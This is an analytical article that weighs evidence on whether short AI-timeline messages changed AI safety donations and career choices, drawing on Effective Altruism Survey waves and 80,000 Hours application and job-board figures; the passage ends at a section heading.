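# Evidence on Whether Short AI Timeline Messages Changed AI Safety Donations and Career Choices

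## The claim, the terms and the dates

AI safety is the research, policy and advocacy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Many of its donors and staff came to it through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out where their money and careers will do the most good. People in both groups spend a lot of time on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A forecast can be a date, a range of dates or the probability that AI will reach that level by a given date.

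The date in a forecast can depend heavily on the level of AI ability it specifies. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task, and the combined answer was 2047. When they asked about every occupation instead, it was 2116. Most of the public argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.

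Short-timeline messaging is public communication that presents very powerful AI as likely or plausible within about ten years in order to prompt action. Prominent forecasts have often been short in recent years, and organisations have used them in appeals. In March 2025, for example, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, told its readers that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030 and suggested that anyone considering an AI-focused career change apply to speak to its advisers.

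The claim under test is that messages about short AI timelines caused people to give more to AI safety or to move into the field. The claim is plausible but hard to check, mostly because ChatGPT and its successors came out in the same years. Someone who left a job in 2023 to work on AI safety may have been persuaded by an alarming forecast or by using ChatGPT.

### From message to action

Suppose a software engineer reads that AGI may arrive by 2030, and six months later she takes a job at a safety organisation. If the message caused the move in the way its senders hope, she believed it enough to change her own forecast, decided that the new date changed what she ought to do, and then acted on that decision. Many readers don't complete all of these steps. Some already held the same forecast, so the message didn't change it, and others accept the date but carry on as before.

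People who share a short timeline disagree about what follows from it, so their decisions are hard to infer from their beliefs. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote jobs, so student groups should plan around a deadline for recruiting and training new ones. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* argues that movement building is worth much less if little time remains, because organisers must plan, run, improve and scale up a programme, and its participants must then advance their careers far enough to do useful research.

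Donors have had a similar argument. One commenter in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* felt that AI was much more pressing than it had been a few years earlier, but still called it very admirable to give to effective global health charities. The effect of short timelines could therefore be positive or negative. They might raise total giving to AI safety, move money from slow projects to fast ones without changing the total, or convince a potential recruit that it is too late to retrain.

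A message can also work without changing anyone's timeline at all. Some people give because somebody asked.

### The date, the danger and the request

Here is an invented line from a fundraising email: "AI that outperforms people at nearly all work could arrive by 2030, nobody knows how to keep it under control, and your gift today will pay for research on the problem." It contains a date, a danger and a request, and the writer could cut any one of them:

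- Without the date: "Nobody knows how to keep AI that outperforms people under control, and your gift today will pay for research on the problem."
- Without the danger: "AI that outperforms people at nearly all work could arrive by 2030, and your gift today will pay for research on it."
- Without the request: "AI that outperforms people at nearly all work could arrive by 2030, and nobody knows how to keep it under control."

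Real communications vary in the same way. AIGSI × AISGF's fundraising page *Preventing AI from killing everyone* names the danger in its title, and its opening appeal describes the work as the most effective way to spend money right now but gives no year. Signatories of the one-sentence statement in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, also without giving a year. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but contains no dated forecast.

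*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, gives many dates and dangers but says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". 80,000 Hours combined dates, dangers and a call to act in one announcement.

One writer publicly withdrew the request in a short-timelines message but stood by its probabilities. In April 2022, a user of LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, urged the leaders of effective altruism to raise a general alarm in *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) gives a better than 30% chance that only three to seven years remained before AI systems became extremely dangerous. Within days, the user added a retraction calling the post rash.

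The claim under test is mainly about the date. If a charity starts to mention 2030 in its emails and donations double, the increase is evidence about the date's effect only if the emails describe the same danger and make the same request as before. In practice, people who come to believe in a near date tend to rewrite the whole appeal. Who receives the request matters too. The Future of Life Institute's signatories wanted laboratories to stop training and readers to sign, and neither request was for a donation or a change of job.

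### What would have happened anyway

A café owner puts out a sign advertising hot soup, and that week she sells twice as much soup as the week before. To tell whether the sign caused the increase, she needs to compare her sales with what she would have sold that same week without the sign. Those hypothetical sales are the counterfactual, which she can estimate but never observe. Suppose she put the sign out because the weather had turned cold. Cold weather also makes people want soup, so it is a confounder, a factor that affects both the sign and the sales and can make them appear linked even if nobody read the sign. If her soup sales had been rising every week since September, there is also a pre-trend, which means the outcome was already moving in that direction before the event that is supposed to have changed it.

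The counterfactual is what the same people would have given to AI safety, or where they would have worked, if they had never encountered the short-timeline message. Capability news is a confounder. It means events that show what AI can do, such as a model release or a benchmark result, whoever reports them. This news leads forecasters to shorten their timelines and publish the new ones, but it also reaches donors and students directly.

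Grace and colleagues' survey shows how hard it can be to separate the effect of messages from the effect of new AI products. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year by which AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task moved thirteen years closer, from 2060 to 2047. In the previous six years it had moved by one year. The survey is a repeated cross-section, which questions a new sample each time instead of following the same people, so it cannot show who changed their minds or why. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the pause letter and the extinction statement were published. The products may well explain the shift, but the two survey figures would look the same if the letter and the statement had caused a good part of it. The shift is also only in AI researchers' beliefs, and does not show that donations changed.

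A stated reason, meaning a person's own account of why they gave or changed career, is useful evidence up to a point. Marketplace's 2023 news report *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* quotes Joshua Clymer, a Columbia student on a gap year at the Center for AI Safety. He explains that he probably won't go back to finish his degree because he wants to work in AI safety now, while he can help prevent a catastrophe. He had just pointed to GPT-4 in telling a friend not to count on a computer science job. GPT-4 may help explain why he stayed away from Columbia, but it cannot explain why he left, because he had decided on the gap year the previous autumn, months before the model came out.

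### Outcomes, from cheap to costly

An outcome is the behaviour that needs explaining. The outcomes we have evidence on require very different amounts of effort and commitment. Stating a priority requires the least, since ranking AI first in a survey takes seconds and commits nobody to anything.

An application takes more effort, perhaps an hour for a career-advice call and several evenings for a fellowship, which is a funded training programme lasting weeks or months that brings people into AI safety work. A donation ranks higher because, unlike an application, it can't be withdrawn. The ranking is rough, since most donors give up less with a twenty-dollar donation than with a serious fellowship application. A job change ranks highest because it can mean lower pay, lost seniority and a move to another city, and takes months to undo.

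Evidence that a message changed something that takes little effort, such as a survey answer, is weak evidence that it changed something that takes much more, such as a career. A message could lead a thousand people to rate AI higher in a survey but produce only a handful of applications and no new researchers. Career changes also depend on other people, because nobody can take a safety job that no employer has opened, and a fellowship with thirty places admits thirty people however many apply. A message that worked very well on potential recruits might therefore increase applications without increasing the number of people hired.

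### What happened when

Much of the available evidence comes from some form of event study, which compares an outcome just before and just after a dated event, so the dates need care. The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported it on 29 March. Counting applications from the printed date would therefore include a week of ordinary applications in the period after the letter. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) covered it the same day. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com, 2025).

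Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shared her forecast no later than 3 August 2022, when Stein-Perlman (2022) linked to it in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. ("TAI" is transformative AI, another of the field's terms for a level of AI ability.) Bowerman (2025) posted the career charity's announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, on 20 March 2025. The table also includes *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read essay series on the prospect of AGI by 2027.

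| Date | Event | Kind | Parts of an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2022 | LessWrong user calls for a "fire alarm" in response to a week of new AI results; withdraws the call on 10 April | Both | Date, danger, request |
| By 3 August 2022 | Cotra moves her median from 2050 to 2040 | Message | Date |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Capability news | None |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Capability news | None |
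| 22 March 2023 (in the press 29 March) | Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter | Message | Danger, request |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction-risk statement | Message | Danger, request |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* | Message | Date, danger, request |
| 20 March 2025 | 80,000 Hours announces its focus on AGI | Message | Date, danger, request |
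| 3 April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues publish *AI 2027* | Message | Date, danger |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Capability news | None |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Two *AI 2027* authors report longer timelines | Message | Date (later) |
| 2 April 2026 | The same two shorten them by about a year and a half | Message | Date |
| 10 November 2026 | *AI 2027* authors respond to a new estimate of the speed of AI progress with a 2027 forecast and a call for a pause | Both | Date, danger, request |

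Three of the messages fit the definition only loosely. The pause letter and the extinction statement don't include a forecast date, and Cotra's median forecast was eighteen years away. The table includes them because any of them could have influenced donors or applicants, and an analyst who left them out might attribute any effect they had to something else.

The first press reports of the pause letter came fifteen days after GPT-4, and *AI 2027* came out fourteen days after the 80,000 Hours announcement, so monthly totals cannot separate the effects of the two events in either pair. Events unrelated to timelines can cause the same problem. For example, FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of effective altruist causes, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT came out.

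A forecaster's median is the date by which they think an event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the most likely year, and it can fall well before the median. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode, and their medians were somewhat later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for AGI from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, and to December 2030 by January 2026. His co-author Eli Lifland moved his from 2031 to 2035.

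Several newspapers reported the change by comparing the old mode with a newer median, which made it look bigger than it was. The message people receive may therefore differ from the one the forecasters sent.

Forecasts then began to move earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and called for a pause or a substantial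 slowdown. Anyone who donated that week after reading the post had seen the news about Anthropic, the 2027 forecast, the warning of danger and the call for a slowdown together.

Whether these forecasts were accurate is a separate question from whether they influenced anyone's decisions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. A good record may well bring a forecaster more attention in the future, but a person who read *AI 2027* in April 2025 and changed jobs that June did so before any of these assessments existed.

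## The Effective Altruism Survey, 2015 to 2024

The effective altruism movement's own survey is the longest-running record of how people in the movement rank AI risk. Since 2015, respondents have rated how much of the movement's resources should go to AI risk, global poverty, animal welfare and other causes. Stating a priority takes less effort than donating or changing careers, so these ratings can show at most whether attitudes changed and roughly when.

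### Who answers and what they rate

According to *Effective Altruism Survey*, the topic page on the movement's online forum, Rethink Charity started the survey in 2014 and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, now runs it. The 2014 questionnaire had only two response options for each cause, so comparable ratings begin in 2015. They continue in the 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024 surveys.

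Anyone who hears of the survey can take it. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited everyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or had any involvement in its community, "however loosely", and included a link for readers to share. Those who helped spread the survey in 2017 included 80,000 Hours, Animal Charity Evaluators and the blogger Scott Alexander.

These channels can affect the results. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, LessWrong members had about 2.5 times the odds of non-members of giving AI risk the highest rating, after adjustment for other differences. If one year's survey circulates more widely on LessWrong than the last, its average rating of AI risk will rise even if nobody has changed their mind. The survey team can't correct for this by weighting the answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the movement.

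Respondents rate each cause from 1 to 5. A 1 means the cause should get no resources, a 2 means it isn't a priority but should get some, and a 3 means it deserves significant resources but less than the top priorities. A 4 means it is a near-top priority, and a 5 means it is the top priority. Respondents can give a 5 to more than one cause, and in 2019 about one in six of those who gave any 5s did.

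The survey is a repeated cross-section, so a higher average rating for AI risk could mean that the same people raised their ratings, that newcomers already favored AI safety when they joined, or that people who prefer global health stopped answering.

The reason for a change in the survey's averages is easy to misjudge. The share of respondents who called themselves left-wing fell between 2022 and 2024, and one reader suspected that many leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. The survey team then traced roughly 700 people across the two waves. Left-wing respondents had disappeared at nearly the same rate as centre-left ones (77% against 73%), but 27% of the left-wing respondents it traced had moved to the centre-left. The 2024 results on cause areas don't use this matching, so for AI risk they show only how the averages changed.

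### AI risk by wave

About 1,850 people rated causes in 2024. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% of them rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, the same share as for global health and poverty. Slightly more people gave the highest rating to AI risk (35%) than to global health and poverty (30%).

| Wave | Rated AI risk top or near-top | Other results for AI risk |
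|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | About 16% wanted it to get no resources |
| 2017 | About 45% | 16% rated it top; about 6% wanted it to get no resources |
| 2018 | 31% to 48% | Median rating of 3 |
| 2019 | 44% to 49% | Third in number of top ratings, just behind climate change |
| 2020 | – | Second-highest mean, level with research on choosing causes |
| 2022 | – | Mean roughly level with global poverty and biosecurity |
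| 2024 | About 70% | 35% rated it top; mean just below 4, median 4 |

The survey team gave the 2018 and 2019 ranges for several causes together. The 2017 figure combines two results from *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017): 62.7% for respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area and 44.6% for everyone else.

McCormick found that the share of respondents who wanted no resources to go to AI risk had already dropped by about ten percentage points by 2017, five years before ChatGPT came out. Earlier forecasts and capability news could have contributed to that drop, but the events of 2022 and 2023 came too late to have done so.

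Support then seems to have levelled off for a while. The share who rated AI risk a top or near-top priority was about 45% in 2017 and no higher than 49% in 2019. In 2019, climate change narrowly overtook AI risk in the number of top ratings. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether this change came from uneven sampling, longtime members changing their minds or newer members caring more about the climate.

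The share of respondents rating AI risk a top or near-top cause rose by at least 21 points from 2019 to 2024. A good part of that rise probably came before ChatGPT. In 2019, 62% rated global poverty top or near-top, at least 13 points more than AI risk. The 2022 wave opened on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release, and closed in December. Respondents in that wave were about as likely to rate AI risk above global poverty as below it. The gap closed partly because global poverty had lost some support since the early waves, but AI risk's own rating also rose steadily between 2019 and 2022.

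It rose again between 2022 and 2024. Whether it rose faster than before is much less clear. Ballan describes the increase since AI risk entered the survey as steady, which suggests that it did not accelerate sharply after 2022.

A bend in the trend would be hard to interpret anyway. Measuring one requires the rate of increase before and after it, and the later rate would come from a single interval between two survey waves. That interval includes ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, the extinction statement, *Situational Awareness*, and most of the aftermath of FTX's collapse, which reduced the money available to the movement. Even with perfect sampling, the survey could not separate the effects of these events.

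More survey waves would help, because they would show whether support jumped in the spring of 2023 or rose gradually over two years. Adding respondents would make little difference. In a random sample of 1,850 people, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of about two points, which is small compared with the changes in question.

Between the 2022 and 2024 waves, in December 2023 and January 2024, about 600 people answered a supplementary questionnaire in which they divided the movement's resources among causes. On average they gave AI risk 23% and global health and development 30%. These shares can't be compared with either wave, because the 2022 wave had no such question and the 2024 wave used different categories. The supplement does show that causes with equal ratings need not be given equal resources, since a person can rate two causes 5 and still want one of them to get more money.

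### Animal welfare and biosecurity

Between 2022 and 2024, only AI risk and animal welfare rose in the ratings. Biosecurity's rating fell, although 62% of respondents still considered it a top or near-top priority, and nuclear security's didn't rise. Nobody promoted these two causes with AI timelines, so they offer a rough comparison. If the movement had simply become more worried about catastrophes, biosecurity's rating should have risen too.

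The contrast with biosecurity suggests that something specific to AI pushed up its rating. Short-timeline messages would fit that description, and so would ChatGPT.

Biosecurity's rating is an imperfect guide to how respondents would have rated AI risk without the messages, though. COVID-19 had probably raised biosecurity's rating in earlier waves, and some of the later fall may be the pandemic fading from memory. Some respondents may also have rated biosecurity lower because they had come to see AI as more urgent. In that case, whatever raised AI risk's rating also partly caused biosecurity's fall, and the gap between the two ratings overstates how much AI risk gained.

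Even the direction of these trends is sometimes uncertain. Nuclear security rose sharply after 2020 according to the analysis of the 2022 wave, but declined from a 2020 peak according to the analysis of the 2024 wave.

The comparison with animal welfare does more to weaken the case that the messages raised support for AI safety. Animal welfare's rating rose after 2022, putting it among the highest-rated causes for the first time, and 21% of respondents called it the top priority. This shows that a cause could gain support in those two years without messages about short timelines or an event like the release of ChatGPT. Support for both causes had also been rising since they entered the survey, so both increases may continue earlier trends.

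### Changes in who answers

A change in who answered the survey could also explain why AI risk and animal welfare rose together. Respondents who describe themselves as highly engaged in effective altruism rate both causes higher than other respondents do, and rate climate change and global health lower. Ballan calls engagement by far the strongest predictor of priorities. The number of people rating causes fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to about 1,850 in 2024. If those who stopped answering were mostly less engaged, ratings of AI risk and animal welfare would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind.

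The share of respondents who were highly engaged rose from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. In 2024, respondents also divided resources between broad groups of causes. The highly engaged gave longtermist causes 38.9% on average, the others gave them 29.7%, and the average for everyone was 35.0%. The highly engaged must therefore have been about 58% of the 2024 sample, because (35.0 − 29.7) ÷ (38.9 − 29.7) = 0.58.

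Higher engagement in the sample probably explains little of the rise in support for AI risk. The share of highly engaged respondents has grown by only three percentage points since 2022. If they rated AI risk a full point higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, that growth would have raised the average rating by 0.03. On the same assumption, the larger increase between 2019 and 2022 would have raised it by 0.11, and support for AI risk grew within both groups in those years. Highly engaged respondents also favour building up the movement itself, but support for that cause didn't rise after 2022.

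That calculation can't detect a change in the kind of people within each group. Critics of the focus on AI might have left while equally engaged supporters of it stayed. In a separate community survey of 398 people in December 2023 and early January 2024, 304 respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied with the movement, and 16% of those 304 named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason. Across the whole sample, 39% had become less engaged over the previous year and 29% more engaged. People who had left altogether would mostly not have answered, so discontent may have been higher than these figures suggest.

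Departures alone could explain the long-run rise, but many people would have to have left. If 45 of 100 people rate AI risk as a top or near-top priority, as in 2017, then 36 of the other 55 would have to leave for the share to reach 70% without anyone joining or changing their mind. That could have happened over seven years in a young movement, but new recruits may also have differed from earlier ones. In 2019, for example, people who had come in through 80,000 Hours were more likely than others to prioritise AI.

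Money may have influenced both groups. Some readers of the 2022 results pointed out that most movement-building grants had gone to longtermist projects, and were not surprised that such projects had many supporters. The survey team agreed that funding and influence affect each other, but suspected that prominent people in the movement had persuaded others independently of grants.

### People who changed their minds

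Some people did move towards AI risk, at least in the early years. Hurford and Barnett (2017) matched 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017, using scrambled email addresses to keep them anonymous. Of these, 36 (19.6%) had raised AI risk to a top or near-top priority and 7 (3.8%) had lowered it from that level. The net gain of 29 was the largest for any cause. Poverty had a net loss of 8 and politics 13.

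The survey's best evidence that people's views changed comes from comparing the answers of people who took it twice. They were a small group who stayed in the movement for two years and used the same email address both times, and they were probably more committed than most. The comparison also doesn't show why their views changed.

Hurford and Barnett noticed that newer members cared less about AI than veterans, and suggested that more exposure to effective altruism makes people more likely to support AI safety. Veterans might also seem to care more because those in their cohort who cared less had left, but that can't explain the 36 people who moved up.

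The 2019 wave has a larger sample but provides weaker evidence. Of 1,944 people who answered a question about whether their main cause had changed since they joined, 42% said it had. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk. Among people who had first cared most about poverty or animals, AI risk was the most common new top priority, though well short of a majority.

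These respondents relied on memory and gave neither a date nor a reason for the change. Still, Rethink Priorities collected their answers three years before ChatGPT's release, when moving from global poverty to AI was already a familiar path in the movement. Anyone who attributes such a move to a later message has to allow for people who would have made it anyway.

### Longtermism and the ten-year worry

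Many people in effective altruism came to AI safety through longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future matter most. Human extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, so on this view even a small reduction in its probability is very valuable. Short timelines allow a simpler argument, because a 30-year-old who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2035 can want more safety research without caring about the distant future.

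If short timelines drove the rise in AI risk's rating, support for it should have come to depend less on longtermism. One test is whether AI risk's rating rose without a matching rise in longtermism. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. By 2024, average agreement had fallen by about 0.1 on a five-point scale, so a spread of longtermism can't explain why AI risk gained support over those two years. But the drop is tiny, and many things besides short timelines, such as ChatGPT, could have persuaded people who were not longtermists.

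The other question is whether longtermists and non-longtermists have moved closer together on AI. Ballan reports that people who endorsed longtermism in 2024 still tended to give AI risk a higher priority, as they had in 2022. If worry about the next ten years had largely replaced worry about the far future, that link should be weak by now, but the survey team found it moderately strong. The link could still have weakened while remaining positive, so the test is to compare its strength in 2022 and 2024.

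A reader who commented on the 2024 results had the impression that most people who think AI could be dangerous within ten years find the near term reason enough to worry, without considering people who won't be born for another century. The survey team called this a reasonable question but gave two pieces of evidence against the reader's impression. People who rated AI risk highly allocated almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes as others did, and a smaller share to near-term causes. They were also more likely to agree with the statement about the long-term future.

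The first piece of evidence is weak because the team named the category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", and the alternatives were near-term work for humans and near-term work for animals. A respondent who expected a catastrophe in 2030 and had no interest in the far future would probably still have put AI safety in the longtermist category. The agreement with longtermism is better evidence because it comes from a question that doesn't mention catastrophes. It suggests that the reader's description fits some supporters of AI safety but doesn't capture most of the difference between supporters and everyone else.

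In 2022, comfort with projects that have a low probability of success but a high payoff predicted support for longtermist causes over near-term ones about as well as concern for the far future did. In 2024, people with this attitude still tended to give AI risk a higher rating. The attitude can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of supporter, because even someone who thinks disaster is near and likely may think any one project has only a small chance of preventing it.

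The results of the 2022 and 2024 waves contain nothing on when respondents expect AGI, so nobody can check whether the respondents who shortened their timelines were the ones who raised their ratings of AI risk. The closest question is in the supplementary survey that began in December 2023. *Time preferences for impact in the EA community* reports that 44% of 377 respondents were roughly indifferent between helping someone today and helping someone indefinitely far in the future. That question is about whose welfare counts, and people who gave the same answer could have AGI forecasts decades apart.

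The survey data also end too early to capture any effect of the 80,000 Hours announcement or *AI 2027*, both from spring 2025. The 2024 wave opened on 9 December 2024, and the organisers planned to close it at the end of the month unless they extended it. In 2025 the survey team said it planned a smaller survey for later that year and the next full one for 2026. In early 2026 the forum's *Effective Altruism Survey* page listed no results from any wave after 2024, and a reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no survey in 2025.

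## Advice requests and career changes at 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has published yearly counts of the people who ask it for career advice, going back to before ChatGPT's release. Asking requires little effort, since the application form takes about ten minutes, according to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*.

80,000 Hours has become a prominent source of short-timeline messages, so if such messages influence people, its own figures on advice requests and career changes should show some of the effect. But over the same years it also hired advisers, reworked its website and bought millions of dollars' worth of advertising, all of which could have affected those figures too.

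### The announcement and its changing date

The charity runs a website, a podcast, a job board, an advising service and a headhunting service to steer people into careers that tackle the world's most pressing problems. It has ranked AI risk first among those problems since 2016, so its March 2025 announcement was mainly a decision to do less on other causes. Old articles on those causes would stay online, but the charity would write very little new about them and do little or no research into careers outside AI.

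Some readers of the forum version objected. One feared that promising people would now struggle to find their way into other causes. A staff member of 80,000 Hours conceded in reply that the charity might not reach its traditional audience as well, which "might even reduce our impact on AI". That is a real possibility, because many people in effective altruism came to AI through global poverty, and the charity may lose some newcomers if it introduces them to AGI first.

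The two published versions of the announcement now give different dates. The forum version still says "by 2030", while the website version, 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, says "within the next decade". According to a footnote, the web page also referred to 2030 through January 2026, so the current page does not show the date given in the 2025 message. The charity still considers 2030 plausible, but it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030, and gives neither period more than a 50% probability.

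When the date changed, the summary's warning and call to action stayed almost word for word the same. The page is therefore a rare example of an appeal in which mainly the date changed. Comparing how many of its readers applied before and after the edit would be an easy but weak test of the date's effect, because AI and the charity's other publications were also changing.

Other pages from 2026 give other dates. In its strategy document, 80,000 Hours (2026) expects AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks "likely by 2040", and potentially much sooner. It chose a conservative date, according to a note, so that the document wouldn't become outdated. That same month, the introduction to an episode of the charity's podcast cited some leading researchers' estimate of a 60% chance that AI would begin automating AI research by the end of 2028. These are different milestones,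 but readers could get very different impressions of how much time is left depending on which page they see.

### Applications before and after ChatGPT

80,000 Hours gives the following totals in its review of 2023 to mid-2025. The growth rates follow from them.

| Year | Advising applications | Growth | Job-board clicks | Growth | Website visits | Newsletter subscribers at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
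| 2020 | 909 | – | 146,532 | – | 3.45 million | 179,337 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 141% | 221,906 | 51% | 2.84 million | 170,725 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 158% | 431,602 | 94% | 4.59 million | 279,037 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 40% | 781,381 | 81% | 6.00 million | 428,532 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 19% | 961,519 | 23% | 6.61 million | 562,535 |

Applications grew fastest in 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT can have affected only the last month of that period. If it doubled applications that December, and they were otherwise even across the year, the 2022 total without it would have been about 5,230, still 138% more than in 2021.

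The best-known messages, the LessWrong "fire alarm" and Cotra's revised forecast, came in 2022, after applications had more than doubled in 2021.

Growth rates usually fall as a service gets bigger, so the slowdown after 2022 doesn't show that ChatGPT and the messages had no effect. Without them, growth in 2023 might have been even lower, perhaps 20%. But the number of applications added each year also fell, from 3,470 in 2022 to 2,286 in 2023 and 1,495 in 2024. If AI news or alarming forecasts brought new people to the charity's advisers, the resulting increase was smaller than the one in 2022.

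The totals also cover every cause, so someone who applied in 2023 to discuss a career in animal welfare counts the same as someone who had just read the pause letter.

### Where the extra applicants came from

In 2021, website visits fell by 18% and the newsletter lost subscribers, but applications rose by 141%. Applications per 10,000 visits rose from 2.6 in 2020 to 7.7 in 2021, 12.4 in 2022, 13.3 in 2023 and 14.3 in 2024, so most of the increase came before ChatGPT.

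80,000 Hours' efforts to get people to apply explain the early jump. After the charity merged its headhunting and advising teams, Niel and Michelle announced a plan to expand the combined team so that it could talk to more people who came through the website. Late in 2021, the charity changed the site to get more visitors to apply, according to its later post about marketing. It also hired two more advisers that year. In a post at the end of the year, it told readers who weren't sure whether to apply to "go for it".

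80,000 Hours increased its marketing spending from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022, mostly on sponsored placements with online creators and free books for people who joined its newsletter. The number of new subscribers rose from 30,000 to 167,000. Staff said in a forum discussion that spending had risen mainly in the second half of 2022, and that only about 7% of the budget directly promoted advising. The rest could still have produced applications, because it brought people to a website that invited them to apply. From 2023 to mid-2025, the charity spent another $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships.

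If visitors in 2024 had applied at the 2022 rate, the charity would have received about 8,160 applications instead of 9,444. The increase in visits therefore can't explain roughly 1,280 of the applications. GPT-4, short timelines and a better website could all have contributed to them.

This is only a rough guide to how much AI news and messages mattered. Their effect could be larger than 1,280 applications, because some of the additional visitors may have come to the site because they were worried about AI. The marketing staff also found that people who arrived through their campaigns were less likely to act on the advice, so the rate among everyone else may have risen by more than the average did. The effect could also be smaller, because the new edition of the charity's career guide, published in 2023, may have prompted some of the applications. Newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher in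 the month after its publication than in the month before.

The number of advising calls is a poor measure of demand. Applications rose by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, but 80,000 Hours' calls fell from 1,423 to 1,317. It had too few advisers to hold many more, and it became more selective about applicants.

### Clicks on the job board

Job-board clicks fit a ChatGPT effect better than applications do. Their percentage growth also peaked in 2022, but it was almost as high in 2023, when clicks rose by about 350,000, the largest increase of any year. Part of that increase came from listing more jobs. Clicks per vacancy rose from 69 in 2021 to 100 in 2022, 150 in 2023 and 175 in 2024. They grew fastest in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, rising 50% compared with 45% the year before.

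If something in 2023 made many people curious about AI safety jobs, it would probably show up first in clicks, because clicking takes little effort. But the job board also lists jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, and the newsletter list grew by more than half in 2023, largely through paid marketing. A breakdown of clicks by cause area would help a lot. If clicks on AI jobs had tripled in 2023 while clicks on global health jobs stayed flat, marketing alone would be a poor explanation.

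Very few clicks on the job board lead to a job. The charity knew of 142 people who found a position through the board in 2024, or about one for every 6,800 clicks that year. It thinks the true number may be up to three times as high, which would be about one for every 2,300 clicks.

### What the charity has published since the announcement

The yearly totals end three months before the March 2025 announcement, and the later figures are less complete. The most relevant of them are for website visits, which a large effect would be expected to raise. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on the second half of 2025 reported that visits fell, and named a cut in marketing as the primary cause. Earlier that year, the charity had concluded that its adverts weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough, and had decided to reduce its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

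Visits fell in the months after the charity sent its most explicit short-timeline message and released a popular video about *AI 2027*. The size of the audience probably depended more on the advertising budget than on anything the charity said about 2030, so the fall doesn't show that the message put people off. The budget may well have mattered more than the charity's messages in the years when the audience was growing, too.

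In the same update, the charity reported that it had learned of around 181 new placements through the job board from a survey of 91 employers. Among the 45 who gave usable answers, the board supplied about 21% of top candidates. It was also sending them more weak candidates than in 2024. This is consistent with interest in these jobs growing faster than the number of people who could do them, but it doesn't show where the interest came from.

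As of September 2026, the latest entry in 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews* covered the second half of 2025. Totals for 2026, once published, will be harder to compare with earlier ones. *AI Uplift for Careers (Free 80,000 Hours Career advising without an application)* (Addison, Luca and Cheng, 2026) introduced an AI adviser that anyone can use without applying. Some people who would once have applied will presumably use the AI instead, so applications could fall even if more people want advice.

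### How the charity counts career changes

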